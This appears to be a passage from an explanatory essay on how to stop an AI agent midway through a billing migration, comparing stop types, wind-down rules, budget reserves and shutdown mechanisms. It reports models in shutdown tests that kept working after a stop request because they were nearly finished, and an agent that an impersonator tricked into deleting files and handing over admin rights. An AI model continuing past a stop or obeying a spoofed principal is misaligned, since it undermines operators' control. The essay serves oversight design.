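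Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* sets rules for Microsoft's own models. The draft is 37 pages long and is intended to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). THE Journal, an education technology magazine, reported in September 2026 that a model must also fail a task if the only way to finish it is to work around the rules.

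These rules would clearly prohibit an agent from starting batch 8 after a stop, but they don't settle whether deleting the copies of batch 7 would count as resisting the shutdown or as part of it. An older Microsoft document, the Responsible AI Standard of 2022, is more practical on this point. According to Perez, it asks developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each would take to reach every place where the system runs. Machine designers collect much the same information when they measure a stopping time.

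### Four reasons for stopping the billing migration

Before starting the migration, the company could do its own risk assessment. It would list the half-finished states a stop might leave, rank them by how quickly each would do harm, and choose which kind of stop to use for each likely reason for stopping.

| Reason for the stop | Stop that fits | Who carries it out | What the agent may still do |
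|---|---|---|---|
| The user changed their mind | Controlled stop with a time limit | The harness | Check batch 7, delete its copies, ask about the refund, report |
| The agent is damaging data | Immediate cut | The harness, when anyone on the team presses the button | Nothing |
| The agent may be compromised | Immediate cut from outside the harness | Security staff | Nothing |
| The budget ran out | Controlled stop that starts before the money is gone, then a pause | The harness, automatically | Finish batch 7 and report |

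**The user changed their mind.** Nobody distrusts the agent, so it can keep working for a minute or so with a password limited to batch 7. It should undo that batch, since the user no longer wants the migration. It should leave the 600 customers in the first six batches where they are unless the user separately asks to move them back.

**The agent is damaging data.** The harness should block every tool call and revoke the agent's passwords, because whatever misunderstanding caused the damage would probably affect the wind-down too. Staff should then repair the records from the logs. They also need to check the backup job quickly. If it is overwriting last night's good backup with damaged records, letting it finish would destroy the best means of repair. Staff can question the agent later with its tools switched off, but they should check its answers against the logs.

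**The agent may be compromised.** If an attacker has planted instructions in the agent's conversation, the attacker may also control what the agent does during a wind-down and what it writes in its report. The harness may be unsafe too if the agent could edit it. Security staff should therefore revoke the agent's access at the databases, the mail system and the payment company, and disconnect its virtual machine from the network. They should avoid switching the machine off straight away. Perez warns that cutting the power can destroy the logs needed to reconstruct what happened.

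An attacker may also send the stop request. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. On the stranger's instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges. The deletion and the transfer were more dangerous than the shutdown, so a wind-down should never include deleting logs or giving anyone new access, whatever the reason for the stop.

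**The budget ran out.** The harness can see this stop coming and keep some money in reserve. It should start a batch only if:

money left ≥ cost of the batch + cost of a wind-down

Suppose the budget is $100, each batch costs $12 and a wind-down costs up to $5. After seven batches, $16 is left, less than the $17 needed for another batch and a wind-down, so the harness stops with every account in one system. Without the $5 reserve, it would complete batch 8 with $4 left and run out a third of the way through batch 9, with no money for repairs.

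If costs rise unexpectedly and the money runs low during batch 7, the reserve can pay for finishing the batch. The company still wants the migration, so finishing the batch, including its 100 emails, makes more sense than undoing it. The harness should then pause the agent and suspend its passwords until somebody approves more money and tells the agent to resume.

People often press stop only because something looks wrong, without knowing which of these reasons applies. The default for an ambiguous pause, which is to suspend the agent's access and keep its conversation and logs, also suits these cases. The company can still allow a wind-down a few minutes later, but it may not be able to reverse a deletion the agent made during one. If waiting is dangerous because invoices are about to go out, the company could use ordinary code to hold them.

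### Whether an agent should do anything after a stop

The simplest rule is that an agent takes no further action after a stop request. Anyone can check the log for violations, because any tool call that starts after the request breaks the rule. Some models in the shutdown tests continued on the grounds that they were nearly finished. Under this rule, they would have had to stop whether or not that was true.

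Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but they favour clear rules when mistakes would do serious harm, when judgment may be unreliable, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. A stop request can meet all three conditions. People may be stopping the agent because its judgment has failed, and an attacker could exploit any exception to the rule.

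On the other hand, half-finished work can hurt people who had no part in the decision, such as customers who receive two bills. Engineers and lawmakers with decades of experience with dangerous machines and workplaces chose to allow some final actions. A strict rule might also make people slower to stop an agent. An employee who knows that pressing the button will take the website down for the night may let an agent that is behaving suspiciously run for another ten minutes.

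People can be reluctant to stop even when the rules require it. Perez cites an aviation finding that pilots break off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although they are required to break off all of them.

A rough calculation shows when a wind-down is worth the risk. Let *R* be the repair cost that a wind-down saves if the agent is working properly, *D* the damage it does if the agent is faulty, and *p* the probability that the agent is faulty. On average, a wind-down is worthwhile if (1 − *p*) × *R* is greater than *p* × *D*, which means:

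*p* < *R* / (*R* + *D*)

Suppose letting a working agent wind down saves $400 of staff time. If a faulty agent with full access might do $50,000 of damage during the wind-down, the company should allow one only if the probability of a fault is below 0.8%. If the agent can change only batch 7 and the harness keeps a copy of everything it deletes, the damage might be $600 at most, and the limit rises to 40%. The dollar amounts are invented, but they show that restricting what the agent can do helps far more than estimating precisely how trustworthy it is.

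When somebody has foreseen a half-finished state, the company can get most of the benefits of both rules by making the model stop at once and having ordinary code handle the wind-down. Anyone could still check that the model had stopped.

It therefore seems best to forbid further action by the model unless the company has approved and tested a wind-down for that particular task. The harness can check each wind-down action against a list of approved ones, which makes this exception almost as easy to verify as a ban on all further action. The list can still be wrong, as the Wisconsin refinery's written shutdown procedure was.

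### What each mechanism assumes

The company also has to check that a stop designed for a machine, a program or a database will work on its agent.

| Mechanism | What it assumes | Whether an agent meets the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 stop | Without power the system can't act, and it is safe where it stops | Partly: the harness can block new actions, but in-flight actions and half-finished work remain |
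| Category 1 stop | The system has a known path to rest, and something outside it can enforce the limit | Only if somebody has listed the final actions and the harness enforces them |
| Category 2 stop | Standing still is safe, and a sensor detects any movement | Sometimes: it depends on the task, and somebody has to build the monitor |
| SIGKILL | The operating system can clean up most of what the program was using | Yes for the harness's memory and open files, no for changes in other systems |
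| SIGTERM, then SIGKILL | The program has shutdown code that can finish within the grace period | Partly: a model's response is less predictable than code and may take longer |
| SIGSTOP | The program can safely continue later from the same point | Often not: records, prices and permissions may have changed |
| Transaction abort | The system records every change and hides unfinished work | Usually for files in a private copy, seldom for outside services |
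| Compensation | A later action can offset each earlier one | Often for bookings and payments, poorly for emails |
| Holding actions back until the end | The task can continue without their real results | Yes for most notifications, no when the agent needs an answer |
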